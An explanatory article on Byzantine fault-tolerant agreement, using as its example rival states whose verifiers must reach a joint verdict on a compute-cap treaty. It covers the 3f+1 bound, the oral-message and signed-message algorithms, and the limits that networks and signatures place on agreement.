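# Byzantine fault-tolerant agreement between verification systems run by rival states

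## What does it mean for verifiers that distrust one another to agree?

Byzantine fault tolerance is the ability of a group of processors, people or institutions to agree on one decision even when some members lie, stay silent or tell different members different things. Engineers developed the theory in the late 1970s while trying to build reliable flight computers for airliners, and designers of aircraft controls and blockchains use it today. Its best-known results are bounds on how many honest members a group needs for any procedure to succeed. Rival states that want to police a treaty together have a similar problem, since each suspects that another may lie about what it has found. Whether the bounds also apply to governments is a separate and harder question.

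### Three states and one data centre

Suppose three states, A, B and C, have signed a treaty that caps the amount of computation a developer may use to train one AI model. A large data centre in A has drawn more electricity over several months than A's declarations explain, and B wants to know whether A broke the cap. No inspectorate has authority over all three states. Each has its own verifier, a system of human analysts or AI models that examines the evidence record (signed meter readings, chip logs and A's declarations) and returns a verdict of violation or no violation. The treaty's penalty is a joint halt to chip sales to A, which has little force unless the states act on the same finding, so they need to turn three verdicts into one.

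The obvious procedure is a majority vote. Each state sends its verdict to the other two, then adopts the majority verdict among the three, including its own. If the evidence is ambiguous, A's verifier may honestly find no violation while B's honestly finds one. C, which would benefit from a quarrel between A and B, can then tell A that it found no violation and tell B that it found one.

| Who is counting | A's verdict | B's verdict | C's verdict, as received | Result |
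|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | no violation | violation | no violation | 2 to 1, no violation |
| State B | no violation | violation | violation | 2 to 1, violation |

A and B each correctly applied the agreed rule to a true report of the other's verdict. They still reached opposite results, each defensible as the majority's, because they hold different lists of votes. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) rejects the direct exchange of votes for the same reason, since a common counting rule is useful only if everyone applies it to the same values.

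C caused this by sending A and B different verdicts. If it had sent both the same false verdict, they would have counted the same total, though the lie could still have decided a close vote. If A and B had reached the same verdict themselves, C's conflicting messages would have changed nothing, because two votes out of three are a majority. The vote can fail when the honest verifiers disagree, which tends to happen when the evidence is hard to interpret, and those are the cases in which the states most need a procedure.

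A and B can compare what C told each of them, but A does not know whether B is honest. If B says C reported a violation and C told A otherwise, A cannot tell whether B or C is lying. Without proof of who said what, more messages cannot settle the question, so tolerating one liar takes at least four participants, and tolerating f liars takes at least 3f + 1.

### Participants and faults

A protocol is an agreed set of rules for who sends what to whom, and when. A participant in a protocol is a party that is controlled independently of the others. If C ran forty copies of its verifier in four cities, it would still be one participant, because one ministry could make all forty send false messages at once.

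The letter n stands for the number of participants, and f for the largest number of faulty ones the protocol is designed to survive, which its designers must assume in advance. In the example, n is 3 and f is 1. (The early papers use m where later ones use f or t.) *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) assumes that the processors have an upper limit on how many of them are faulty but don't know which ones. Similarly, A and B may be confident that at most one state is cheating without knowing whether it is C. If two states cheat, a protocol built for f = 1 guarantees nothing. In the example, the vote failed with only one liar, even though the honest participants formed a majority (n > 2f, the condition known as an honest majority).

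A Byzantine fault is any departure from the protocol, whatever caused it. C commits one when it sends two verdicts, when it sends none, or when a failing server in its capital garbles the message by accident. *SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978), which describes an aircraft computer, gives the original reason for treating sabotage and breakdown alike. The computer's designers could rule out only behaviour they could prove to be sufficiently improbable, so they had to plan for the worst a broken part might do, even where that looked "unrealistically malicious".

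A participant that follows the protocol is called "honest", or in other papers "loyal", "correct" or "nonfaulty". These terms are misleading. He and Yu (2026) explain in *The Honest Quorum Problem* that honesty covers identity, communication and compliance with the protocol, but does not imply that a participant's judgement is right. If B's verifier misreads the power data and B faithfully sends the mistaken verdict to both other states, B is still honest in this sense.

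C's fault is equivocation, which Clement, Junqueira and colleagues, in *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation*, describe as making conflicting statements to different processes. Formal definitions limit it to a single round of voting, as in *Revisiting Fast Tendermint* (2026), a paper on one voting protocol, where a process equivocates if it sends votes with different contents for the same round. This limit matters for a treaty, because a state that changes its verdict between rounds, after new meter data comes in, has not equivocated. Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen (2012), in *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement*, attribute the steepness of the three-for-one requirement to the ability to equivocate.

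### What the protocol has to achieve

A participant decides when it outputs a verdict that it cannot take back. *What is Consensus?* (Nayak and Abraham, 2019) sets three requirements on those decisions, and *A Simple Phase-King Protocol with Predictions* (2026) states them in nearly the same words.

Agreement means that no two honest participants decide differently. The vote above violates it, since A decides "no violation" and B decides "violation".

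Validity requires that if all honest verifiers start with the same verdict, that verdict is the outcome. Without this requirement the problem would be trivial, because a protocol that always returned "no violation" would never produce a disagreement. If only B and C are honest and both find a violation, the outcome must be "violation", however A votes. Validity does not determine the outcome when honest verifiers start with different verdicts.

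Termination means that every honest participant eventually decides.

Of the three, validity varies most from paper to paper, and a treaty drafter would have to choose a version. Under weak validity, which Nayak and Abraham present as a convenience for proving impossibility results, the protocol must adopt a verdict that all participants share only if all of them are honest. A single cheat removes that requirement, which makes weak validity nearly useless to states that adopt a protocol because they expect cheating. External validity requires the decided value to pass a test that every honest participant can run for itself; *Revisiting Fast Tendermint* uses validity in this sense. The three states could, for example, refuse any verdict that does not cite a complete and properly signed evidence record. He and Yu note that such tests fit into a protocol only when every compliant participant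 would get the same answer, as with checking a signature but not with weighing ambiguous power data.

*A Simple Phase-King Protocol with Predictions* defines a weaker goal than full agreement, called graded consensus, in which each participant outputs a verdict and a grade of 0 or 1. If any honest participant holds a verdict at grade 1, every honest participant holds that verdict, though perhaps at grade 0. A state holding "violation" at grade 1 could announce it knowing that no honest state would contradict it, but at grade 0 it would do better to wait. The procedure takes two rounds of messages and requires that fewer than a third of the participants be faulty, so three states with one liar among them cannot use it.

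Computer scientists sort these requirements into safety and liveness. Safety means that nothing bad ever happens. Here it covers agreement, which rules out conflicting decisions, and validity, which rules out wrong ones. Liveness means that something good eventually happens. Here it covers termination, which requires that the participants eventually reach a decision. A decision counts as wrong only if it violates validity, given the honest participants' inputs, so a false finding about the data centre can still satisfy safety.

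Raising the quorum, the number of matching votes a participant needs before it acts, from two out of three to three out of three strengthens safety but weakens liveness. A and B can then never decide differently, because each needs the other's vote and each sends the same vote to everyone. But C can block a decision indefinitely by withholding its vote, or it can send a matching vote to A and a contrary one to B, so that A decides and B never does. Under the two-vote rule, A and B always reach a decision once all three votes are in, though not always the same one, and C's silence can prevent a decision only when A and B differ. Under the unanimous rule, C can prevent a decision even when they agree. Outsiders can date a breach of safety to the day two honest states announced opposite verdicts, but they can't date a breach of liveness, because the missing verdict could always still arrive.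 A state that prefers no verdict can use this as an excuse for years.

All of this assumes that every message arrives by a known deadline, a condition called synchrony. Agreement is harder when states can delay their messages.

### Where the problem came from

In 1973 NASA asked SRI, a research institute in California, to build an experimental computer that could control the safety-critical functions of an aircraft, according to SRI's *Software implemented fault tolerance*. Wensley and colleagues explain that NASA was studying airliners that would save fuel by flying with greatly reduced stability margins, and that would depend on their computers to fly safely. Their machine, SIFT, ran each critical task on several processors and typically took a two-out-of-three vote on the results.

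The designers at first assumed that simple majority voting would be enough. Pease and colleagues call this assumption naive in their conclusion and say that its gradual collapse led to their results. The assumption was common. Lamport later wrote in a note on the 1980 paper that people at the time generally believed three processors were enough to tolerate one fault.

One faulty clock can defeat two good ones without any malice. SIFT's processors had to keep roughly the same time, and in the traditional method each clock reads all three and resets itself to the middle value. Suppose two good clocks read 12:00:00 and 12:00:02, and a faulty third clock shows 11:59:59 to the first and 12:00:03 to the second. Each good clock finds its own reading in the middle and changes nothing, so the two drift apart until the system fails. These readings are only for illustration; the real tolerances were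 millionths of a second. According to Wensley and colleagues, a badly degraded pulse that two detectors pick up at slightly different moments could be enough to cause this.

Pease and colleagues defined a goal to be met before any votes are counted, which they called interactive consistency. Every honest participant must end up with the same list of everyone's values, and the entries for honest participants must be the values they really hold. A liar's entry can be anything, as long as every honest participant records the same one, and nobody needs to find out who lied. Under the treaty, A and B would hold the same three verdicts, including the same entry for C, so any counting rule would give them the same answer.

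NASA and a US Army ballistic-missile-defence centre funded the 1980 work, and the 1982 paper had NASA, missile-defence and Army Research Office funding. The second paper added simpler algorithms and gave the problem its name. Lamport thought that the dining philosophers puzzle was famous because of its story, so he wrote one about generals who surround a city and may have traitors among them. His note on the 1982 paper says that the generals were originally Albanian, because he assumed nobody from so closed a country would be around to object. He changed this after a colleague pointed out that Albanians also live elsewhere.

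### The condition that nobody defined

The story opens with two conditions, which the paper labels A and B (unrelated to the states above). Condition A is that all loyal generals decide on the same plan. Condition B is that a small number of traitors cannot cause the loyal generals to adopt a bad plan. Lamport and colleagues note that condition B would require a precise definition of a bad plan, and write that "we do not attempt to do so".

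In "The Byzantine Generals Problem", each general sends out his opinion, and all of them combine the opinions by the same robust method, such as a majority vote. A few traitors can then sway the result only if the loyal generals were almost evenly divided, "in which case neither decision could be called bad." That is reasonable enough for a choice between attack and retreat, but not for inspecting a data centre. The training run in A either exceeded the cap or it did not, so when honest verifiers split, one side is wrong, and a liar who tips the count can make the group adopt the false finding.

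The paper then narrows the problem to one commander sending an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. The paper's bounds, including the need for more than three participants per traitor, are theorems about these two requirements. The first requirement preserves condition A in full. The second preserves only part of condition B, the guarantee that an honest participant's opinion reaches the others unaltered. The theorems do not cover whether that opinion is sound.

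Engineers can treat the quality of the inputs as a separate problem from agreement, and "The Byzantine Generals Problem" (1982) recommends several independent input devices wherever an input is important. The parties to a treaty can't separate the two as easily, because the data centre is on A's territory and A's technicians can reach the meters. If those technicians alter a meter that all three verifiers rely on, the three states can agree on time to clear a run that broke the cap, even if every honest report is counted as sent and A follows the protocol exactly.

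## Why can one liar defeat two honest participants?

In the data-centre case, A and B used a majority vote and barely checked with each other. But if the states' messages are unsigned, no procedure can guarantee that A and B will expose C or at least stop it from dividing them, even with weeks of cross-checking and every message arriving by a known deadline. An unsigned message is like a phone call, in that the listener knows who is speaking but cannot later prove to anyone else what the caller said.

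### Two situations that A cannot tell apart

C takes the role of the commander in the problem that Lamport and colleagues posed, and A and B are the lieutenants. C sends its verdict to A and B, who then tell each other what they heard. As in that problem, A and B must record the same verdict for C, and if C is honest, that verdict must be the one C sent.

Suppose C is honest and B is the liar. C tells A and B "violation", but B tells A that C said "no violation". A must record "violation", because an honest C sent it.

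Now suppose C is the liar and B is honest. C reports "violation" to A and "no violation" to B, and B accurately tells A what it heard. A has received the same two messages as before, so it must record "violation". By the same reasoning, B must record "no violation" whenever C reports that to it, whatever A reports. A and B therefore record different verdicts for C.

A could refuse to record any verdict when the two reports conflict. Dolev (1981) rejects this option in *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment* because, if B is the liar, A would discard an honest state's verdict. B could then suppress any verdict it disliked by misquoting it.

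Lamport and colleagues tell their readers to be very suspicious of this kind of reasoning, because they have seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. The argument covers only one exchange of reports, which leaves open whether a longer protocol might expose the liar. Pease and colleagues had already proved in 1980 that three participants cannot guarantee agreement if one lies, even if they exchange messages for infinitely many rounds.

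### Six devices in a ring

Fischer, Lynch and Merritt gave a much simpler proof in *Easy Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Consensus Problems* (1986). It assumes that a working three-state protocol exists and derives a contradiction. The protocol can be any set of three programs, one per state, in which each program starts with its own state's verdict, exchanges messages with the other two, and eventually decides.

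Install these programs on six devices, two for each state. A1, B1 and C1 start with "violation", while A2, B2 and C2 start with "no violation". Then connect them in a ring, in this order:

A1 – B1 – C1 – A2 – B2 – C2 – back to A1

Each A, B or C device sits between one device of each of the other two types, so its program has the two neighbours it was designed for and runs as usual.

Nobody would operate a treaty with six devices in a ring, and the protocol's guarantees do not cover that arrangement. Roughgarden (2021) points out in *Foundations of Blockchains Lecture #3* that the programs might run forever. The proof avoids this problem by showing that certain neighbours in the ring are in exactly the position of two honest states in an ordinary three-state case.

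Take B1 and C1. Imagine a real case in which B and C are honest, both find a violation, and A is the liar. A runs four programs inside its own ministry, those of A2, B2, C2 and A1, linked as they are in the ring. It sends C whatever A2 would send, and sends B whatever A1 would send. B and C now receive exactly the messages that B1 and C1 receive in the ring, so they behave identically. Since the protocol works, validity obliges B and C to decide "violation", and B1 and C1 must do the same. Two other pairs of neighbours give similar results:

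| Honest states and their verdicts | Liar | Programs the liar runs | What must happen in the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C, both "violation" | A | A2, B2, C2, A1 | By validity, B1 and C1 decide "violation" |
| A and B, both "no violation" | C | C2, A1, B1, C1 | By validity, A2 and B2 decide "no violation" |
| C "violation", A "no violation" | B | B2, C2, A1, B1 | By agreement, C1 and A2 decide the same |

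C1 must decide "violation" and A2 must decide "no violation", but they must also reach the same decision. No protocol can satisfy all three rows, so the assumed protocol does not exist.

The liar only needs to run copies of the protocol's own programs, not find a weakness in them. The proof holds for any number of messages with any content, so more cross-checking doesn't help. It shows that at least one of the three situations in the table defeats any given protocol, though not that the protocol fails against every liar. The states cannot know in advance which of them will lie.

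One liar can also defeat a weaker requirement called crusader agreement, which lets a state record "undecided" provided that no two honest states ever record opposite verdicts. This follows because C1 and A2 reach opposite verdicts in the ring. Fischer, Lynch and Merritt also rule out weak agreement, which requires only weak validity.

Even if the participants use random choices, at least one of the three rows must fail at least a third of the time. The rows cannot all hold in any single run of the ring, so their chances of failing must add up to at least one. Decentralized Thoughts' *Crusader Agreement with ≤ 1/3 Error is Impossible for n ≤ 3f* (2021), a post on a distributed computing blog, uses this argument to extend the impossibility to crusader agreement. The exact limit for ordinary agreement is a little worse. Graham and Yao (1989), in *On the Improbability of Reaching Byzantine Agreements*,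 calculated that three participants, one of them a liar of unlimited cunning, can agree with probability at most (√5 − 1)/2, or about 62%. A treaty could hardly rely on a procedure that a determined liar can break more than a third of the time.

### From three states to any number

The same result rules out every group in which liars could make up a third of the participants. Suppose six states had a protocol that worked even if two of them lied. Each of A, B and C could then play two of the six roles, entering its own verdict for both. If one of the three lied, only two of the six roles would be faulty, so the two honest states would always agree. But the three-state result shows that this is impossible.

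If n is at least 3 and at most 3f, the n participants can be split into three groups of one to f members each. A protocol that let n participants tolerate f liars would then let three participants tolerate one, with each of the three acting as all the members of one group. So tolerating f liars takes at least 3f + 1 participants.

This condition is much stricter than an honest majority. Five states with two liars have an honest majority but still cannot guarantee agreement. A group of four, five or six states can tolerate only one liar, and tolerating two requires at least seven states.

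### How four states survive one liar

If a fourth state, D, joins the treaty, the states can use Lamport and colleagues' algorithm for one liar, OM(1) (OM stands for "oral message"). It has two rounds. In the first, C sends its verdict to A, B and D. In the second, each of the three tells the other two what it heard from C. Each then holds three reports of C's verdict, one direct and two relayed, and records the majority.

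The table gives two runs. In one, the sender, C, lies by telling A and D "violation" and B "no violation". In the other, C honestly tells everyone "violation", but the relay, D, misquotes C to A and B.

| Run | Who is recording | Heard from C | Relayed by the others | Recorded for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C lies | A | violation | B: no violation; D: violation | violation |
| C lies | B | no violation | A: violation; D: violation | violation |
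| C lies | D | violation | A: violation; B: no violation | violation |
| D lies | A | violation | B: violation; D: no violation | violation |
| D lies | B | violation | A: violation; D: no violation | violation |

When C lies, all three recipients are honest, so they end up with the same three reports and the same majority, which for B is the opposite of what C told it. When D lies, A and B each hold two true reports, one from C and one from the other, which outvote D's. With only three states, A would hold one report from C and one from B, with no majority if they disagreed.

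C can also stay silent, in which case the algorithm substitutes a default ("retreat" in the generals' story). If the default here were "no violation", and C told A "violation" but said nothing to B or D, all three would record "no violation" for C. Any fixed default preserves agreement, but drafters would need to choose it carefully because it determines what a state gains by refusing to report.

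A liar can still choose which false verdict the others record for it, as C did by sending "violation" to two of three states. According to a course text from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, no protocol can prevent this, because a faulty participant can claim a false input and otherwise follow the rules.

To reach a joint verdict, the four states run the algorithm four times, once with each state as the sender. The four runs can share the same two rounds. Every honest state then has the same list of four verdicts, a property called interactive consistency. If the states decide by majority vote, the joint verdict also satisfies validity, since three honest states that agree will outvote the fourth. They need a tie-break rule for lists that split two against two.

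### More liars

The general algorithm, OM(m), is recursive and tolerates m liars among at least 3m + 1 participants. In OM(0), the sender sends its value and each recipient uses what it receives. In OM(m), the sender sends its value to everyone, and each recipient then passes on what it received by acting as the sender in a run of OM(m − 1) among the recipients. Each recipient then takes the majority of the values it has obtained.

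With seven states and two liars, each of the six recipients uses OM(1) to pass on the verdict it received from the sender. If the sender is a liar, at most one recipient is too. OM(1) tolerates one liar among six states, so the honest recipients obtain identical lists and record the same verdict.

If the sender is honest, both liars may be among the six recipients, which is more than OM(1) can generally tolerate. OM(1) still works here because when an honest recipient passes on the verdict, each honest listener gets at least three true reports and at most two false ones. Each honest recipient therefore ends up with at least four true values out of six. Lamport and colleagues prove more generally that OM(m) delivers an honest sender's value despite k liars whenever there are more than 2k + m participants.

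The number of messages grows quickly as states are added. With four states, the sender sends three messages and the recipients send six, nine in total. With seven states, the total is 6 + 30 + 120 = 156. These counts are for one sender, and the last column multiplies them by the number of states that must report.

| Liars tolerated | States | Rounds | Messages for one sender | Messages for all senders |
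|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 36 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 156 | 1,092 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 3,609 | 36,090 |

OM(m) takes m + 1 rounds, and no protocol that guarantees agreement despite m liars can always finish in fewer. Roughly, with only m rounds, a new liar could interfere in every one. In *An Efficient Algorithm for Byzantine Agreement without Authentication* (1982), Dolev, Fischer and colleagues credit Lynch and Fischer with the first proof of this limit.

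Their own algorithm needs far less communication when there are many liars but takes 2f + 3 rounds. It relies on two thresholds. If f + 1 participants support a claim, at least one of them is honest, and if 2f + 1 support it, at least f + 1 are honest. With two liars, it would take seven rounds, compared with three for OM(2). That trade might make sense for a computer network but probably not for a handful of governments. They can easily send a thousand short messages, but each extra round means another deadline for every ministry. If each round took a week, the algorithm would take seven weeks instead of three.

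### When states talk through an intermediary

So far every state has been able to contact every other directly, but rival governments often have to pass messages through a third country. Dolev (1982), in *The Byzantine generals strike again*, proved that agreement is possible if and only if the liars number less than a third of the participants and less than half of the network's connectivity. Connectivity is the smallest number of participants whose removal would split the network into parts that cannot reach each other. To tolerate f liars, a network must therefore stay connected after the removal of any 2f participants.

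Four states, A, B, C and D, can normally reach agreement even if one of them lies. But suppose A and B will not speak to each other, so C and D carry their messages. If C alters everything it carries, A receives one version of B's messages from C and another from D, and cannot tell which is true. Dolev's 1981 paper calls such a go-between a "filter" and notes that A and B would be no better off if they knew that the liar was either C or D. Tolerating one liar among four states therefore requires a direct line between every pair.

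A fifth state, E, would solve this. If every other pair of states had a direct line, A and B could send each message separately through C, D and E. At most one would alter it, so at least two true copies would get through. In general, to tolerate f liars, two states without a direct line need 2f + 1 routes that share no intermediary, so that at least f + 1 copies arrive intact.

Agreement is harder if all the states communicate only through one neutral capital. That capital can lie, so it counts as a participant, and removing it would cut the other states off from one another. The bound then allows no liars. The states could still agree if they were certain that the capital relayed every message faithfully, but they wanted a protocol so that they wouldn't have to trust any one party completely.

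The connectivity condition assumes that links work in both directions. Tseng and Vaidya (2012), in *Exact Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs*, note that the condition is no longer necessary in this form when links are one-way, although 3f + 1 participants are still needed.

### Agreeing on a number

Agreeing on an approximate number, such as roughly how much energy the training run used, is just as hard as agreeing on an exact one. Lamport and colleagues show this with generals who must attack within ten minutes of one another. The equivalent for the states is to require only that the honest recipients' figures be within 10 gigawatt-hours of each other and, if the sender is honest, within 10 gigawatt-hours of the figure it sent.

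Any method for approximate agreement among three participants can be turned into a method for exact agreement. C sends 100 to mean "violation" and 200 to mean "no violation". A recipient that ends up with 110 or less records "violation", and one that ends up with 190 or more records "no violation". A recipient with a number in between asks the other recipient what it recorded and copies the answer. If the other has no answer either, it records "no violation".

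If C is honest, both recipients' figures are within 10 of the number it sent, so any honest recipient decodes the verdict correctly without asking. If C is the liar, A and B are both honest and their figures are within 10 of each other, so one cannot be at or below 110 while the other is at or above 190. Both therefore decode the same verdict, or at least one of them has to ask. Either way, they end up with the same record. The three states would then reach exact agreement despite one liar, which the ring proof shows is impossible.

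A wider tolerance doesn't help, because the argument still works with code numbers that are further apart. The same grouping argument covers larger numbers of states, so approximate agreement also needs at least 3f + 1 participants to tolerate f liars.

### What the bound assumes

OM(m) depends on three assumptions about messages: every message sent is delivered correctly, the receiver knows who sent it, and the absence of a message can be detected. If the line between A and B fails, the others cannot distinguish this from a fault in A or B, so a cut cable can use up the one fault that four states can tolerate. Knowing the sender requires fixed lines, or at least lines on which no state can impersonate another. Detecting an absent message requires a deadline that allows for the longest time a message can take to prepare and send, plus any difference between the clocks, and this does not work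 if a state can delay messages without limit. Even when all three assumptions hold, the impossibility proof shows that the honest states cannot guarantee agreement when n is 3f or less.

Dolev, Fischer and colleagues warn that with more than f liars, the honest participants may fail to agree without noticing. If two of four states lie, the two honest ones could complete every step of OM(1) and announce opposite verdicts, each believing the procedure had worked.

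One liar can defeat two honest participants mainly because it can misreport what others said. In the pair of scenarios, B misquotes C. In the first row of the ring table, A talks to C as if B had found no violation, when B had found one. Pease and colleagues write that their negative result "depends strongly" on this ability. They also prove that if liars can withhold what they have heard but cannot alter it, agreement is possible however many participants are liars.

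Decentralized Thoughts' *Byzantine Agreement is Impossible for n ≤ 3f* (2019) generalizes the condition to require that the liars be able to simulate n + f participants. In the three-state case, these are the four programs that A ran in its ministry. With unforgeable signatures, A could still lie about its own verdict, but it could not simulate B because it could not forge B's messages.

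## What do unforgeable signatures change?

The recipient of a digitally signed message can use it to show others what the sender said, which an unsigned message does not allow. Each state keeps a secret signing key and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check who signed a message and whether it has been altered. Lamport and colleagues add to their three assumptions about messages that nobody can forge an honest general's signature or alter what he signed without detection, and that anyone can verify the signature. They assume nothing about traitors' signatures, so traitors may share their keys and sign for one another. They still assume that every message arrives by a known deadline.

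### No more misquoting

Without signatures, A could not tell whether B was misquoting C or C had sent two different verdicts. With signatures, B has to attach C's signed statement to any claim about what C said. If C signed only "violation", B cannot back up a claim that C said "no violation", and A ignores it. If B produces a signed "no violation", A has two conflicting statements signed by C, which prove that C equivocated.

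Katz (2021) notes in *Broadcast and Byzantine Agreement* that the ring proof also no longer applies, because a liar cannot simulate states whose signatures it cannot forge.

Three states can therefore cope with one liar. Lamport and colleagues' algorithm for this is SM(1), for "signed message". C signs its verdict and sends it to A and B, and each forwards the signed copy to the other. If all the signed copies a state receives show the same verdict, it records that verdict. If they differ, or if it receives none, it records a default, which in a treaty could be "no verdict".

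| Run | Signed verdicts A holds | Signed verdicts B holds | Recorded for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C signs "violation" for both; B lies about it | violation | (B is the liar) | violation |
| C signs "violation" for A, "no violation" for B | both | both | no verdict |
| C signs "violation" for A, sends B nothing | violation | violation, from A | violation |

### The last-minute message

The procedure can fail if C sends its verdict just before the final deadline, as Decentralized Thoughts (2019) shows with a simple two-round version. C sends nothing in round one. Just before the deadline of round two, it sends a signed "violation" to A alone. A has no time to forward it, so A records "violation" while B records "no verdict". Adding a third round does not help, because C can wait until the end of that round.

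The remedy is to require more signatures on later messages. In the protocol from *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement* (Dolev and Strong, 1982), a verdict counts in round k only if it arrives with the signatures of k different participants, including the sender. An honest state that accepts a verdict adds its own signature and forwards the verdict with all its signatures in the next round. C's last-minute message to A has one signature but needs two in round two, so A rejects it. Only B could supply the missing signature, and B signs only verdicts it has accepted.

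Liars can sign one another's verdicts, so a protocol that tolerates f liars runs for f + 1 rounds. Suppose C and D are the liars in a group of four, and the protocol has three rounds. They can withhold a verdict in round one and send it to A in round two with both their signatures. A accepts it, adds a third signature and forwards it to B, which accepts it in round three. If C and D wait until round three to send it, A and B reject it because it needs three signatures and has only two.

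The general argument has two cases. An honest state that accepts a verdict before the last round still has time to forward it to everyone. If it accepts one in the last round, the chain carries f + 1 signatures, so at least one comes from an honest state that accepted the verdict earlier and has already forwarded it. All honest states therefore finish with the same set of verdicts and record the same result. If the sender is honest, it signs only one verdict and nobody can forge another, so the honest states record the one it sent.

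This argument does not depend on the number of honest states, so signed broadcast from one sender works with any number of liars, although Lamport and colleagues call the problem vacuous when there are f liars and fewer than f + 2 participants, because agreement needs at least two honest ones.

Signatures also reduce the number of messages. In Dolev and Strong's protocol, each state forwards at most two different verdicts from the same sender, because two are enough to show that the sender lied. With seven states and a protocol that tolerates two liars, one sender's verdict takes 36 messages if everyone follows the rules, compared with 156 without signatures.

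Unforgeable signatures do not reduce the number of rounds needed. With three states and a single round, A and B each receive only one message, from C. If C honestly tells both "violation", both must decide "violation". If C instead tells only B "no violation", A sees no difference and still decides "violation", so B must do the same. If C then tells A "no violation" as well, B sees no difference and again decides "violation", but C has now honestly told both "no violation", so both should decide "no violation". Dolev and Strong extend this argument to more rounds and prove that f rounds are never enough, even if the liars only fail to pass messages on.

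Protocols that use random choices can beat this limit on average, but they would not make agreement faster in a small treaty. *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* reports an expected 10 rounds, or 16 against a stronger adversary, however many participants there are. Signed broadcast takes two rounds to tolerate one liar and three to tolerate two.

### Messages through third countries

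With signatures, two states that cannot talk directly need only f + 1 separate routes between them instead of 2f + 1, because the recipient can detect altered copies and needs only one intact copy. If A and B refuse to speak and rely on C and D to carry their messages, the four states can now tolerate one liar, but they need a third round.

With unforgeable signatures, a single neutral capital that carries all messages can no longer change what a state said, but it can still deliver a signed verdict to A and withhold it from B, leaving them with different records.

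### Why liars must be a minority

Signed broadcast lets honest states agree on what each state said, but a treaty also needs a joint verdict. As in the unsigned case, each state can broadcast its verdict and take the majority of the resulting list. If honest states outnumber liars and every honest state finds a violation, the majority verdict is a violation. If three of five states are liars, the two honest ones still hold identical lists and reach the same result, but the liars may have determined it.

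No other way of combining the verdicts avoids this. Katz remarks that agreement on everyone's inputs "only makes sense" when fewer than half the parties are corrupt, but doesn't explain why. To prove this, suppose that four states had a protocol that worked despite two liars. B and D vote "violation", while A and C vote "no violation". All four follow the protocol exactly, except that some may lie about what they found.

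| Who is honest | What the liars do | What the protocol must deliver |
|---|---|---|
| B and D, who found a violation | A and C vote "no violation" whatever they found | By validity, B and D decide "violation" |
| A and C, who found no violation | B and D vote "violation" whatever they found | By validity, A and C decide "no violation" |
| All four, who read the evidence differently | There are none | By agreement, all four decide the same |

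Each state receives the same messages in all three rows. B and D must decide "violation" when A and C are lying, so they also decide it when everyone is honest. A and C still decide "no violation" in that case, so the protocol breaks agreement even though nobody lied.

If n is at most 2f, the participants can be split into two camps of at most f each, and the same argument applies. So a joint verdict requires n > 2f, an honest majority, even with perfect signatures. Randomization does not remove this requirement, for the same reason as in the ring proof.

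The proof of the 3f + 1 rule relies on a dishonest participant that sends conflicting reports to the others. Here, each dishonest state sends every other state the same report under its own valid signature. The others cannot detect the lie, because the state misreports only what its own verifier found.

An honest majority is also sufficient when messages meet their deadlines, since broadcasting and counting then works. The smallest workable groups are:

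| Liars tolerated | One state's verdict, signed | Joint verdict, signed | Either, unsigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |

In the original data-centre case, signed broadcast exposes C's two contradictory verdicts, so A and B both record "no verdict" for C. That leaves one vote for each verdict, and A and B reach the same result by applying the treaty's tie-break rule. Validity permits either result because the honest states disagreed. C could have decided the result by sending A and B the same vote.

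### Two states

With only A and B, one possible liar is half the group, and signatures do not help because they prevent one state from misquoting another to a third. Lamport and colleagues dismiss the two-general version of their broadcast problem as trivial, because the recipient can accept whatever the sender tells it. Each state can easily learn the other's vote, but problems arise when the votes differ.

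Suppose A votes "no violation" and B votes "violation". The treaty could count a split as a violation, but then B could convict an innocent A by lying. If it counts a split as no violation, A can always clear itself. If each state keeps its own finding, neither can impose a false verdict on the other, but they end up with opposite verdicts.

A's signed vote cannot convince B that A is innocent, because A would send the same message if it were guilty. B's accusation does not convince A either. The two can still agree on a rule for resolving split votes and apply it faithfully, if they accept that it will sometimes override an honest state's finding. To persuade each other, they need something other than votes, such as evidence that both can check.

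### Outsiders who act on the verdict

A joint halt to chip sales may depend on exporters and customs offices that took no part in the protocol. Signed broadcast protects only participants who were present throughout, because a chain of signatures is valid only if it arrived on time. As Decentralized Thoughts explains, a participant cannot later prove to an outsider that it did.

Outsiders who only listen need an honest majority even to learn what one sender said. If at least half the group are liars, they can stage two complete and apparently honest runs with different outcomes, and show a different one to each of two outsiders. *Consensus Under Adversary Majority Done Right* (Sridhar, Tas and colleagues, 2024) uses this limit to explain why some protocols claim to survive 99% liars while other papers prove that none can survive 50%.

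Outsiders benefit from being able to pass signed messages to one another. Sridhar and colleagues give a protocol that never shows conflicting records to outsiders who check in only occasionally, even if 99% of participants lie, but it guarantees new decisions only while fewer than half lie. If most states are honest, they can use a simpler method in which each state signs the final verdict and exporters act once f + 1 states have signed the same one, since at least one of them must be honest. With three states and one liar, exporters need two signatures.

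### What the signatures rest on

Katz stresses that all parties must hold the same public key for each participant. If C gives A one key and B another, it can sign "violation" with the private key that matches A's copy. When A forwards the message, the signature fails against B's copy, so it looks forged. B cannot tell whether A or C is to blame, which is the problem that signatures were meant to solve.

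Even when states have agreed on keys, an intelligence service may steal one. If B is a liar and has C's signing key, it can again invent statements by C. In *Authenticated Broadcast with a Partially Compromised Public-Key Infrastructure*, Gordon, Katz and colleagues consider broadcast that must still protect honest participants whose keys have leaked. With *n* participants, *a* liars and at least one stolen key, they show that this is possible only if *n* > 2*a* + min(*a*, *c*), where *c* is the number of stolen keys. Three states therefore cannot handle one liar and one stolen key. With two liars, one stolen key raises the minimum from four states to six, and two stolen keys raise it to seven, the same as without signatures.

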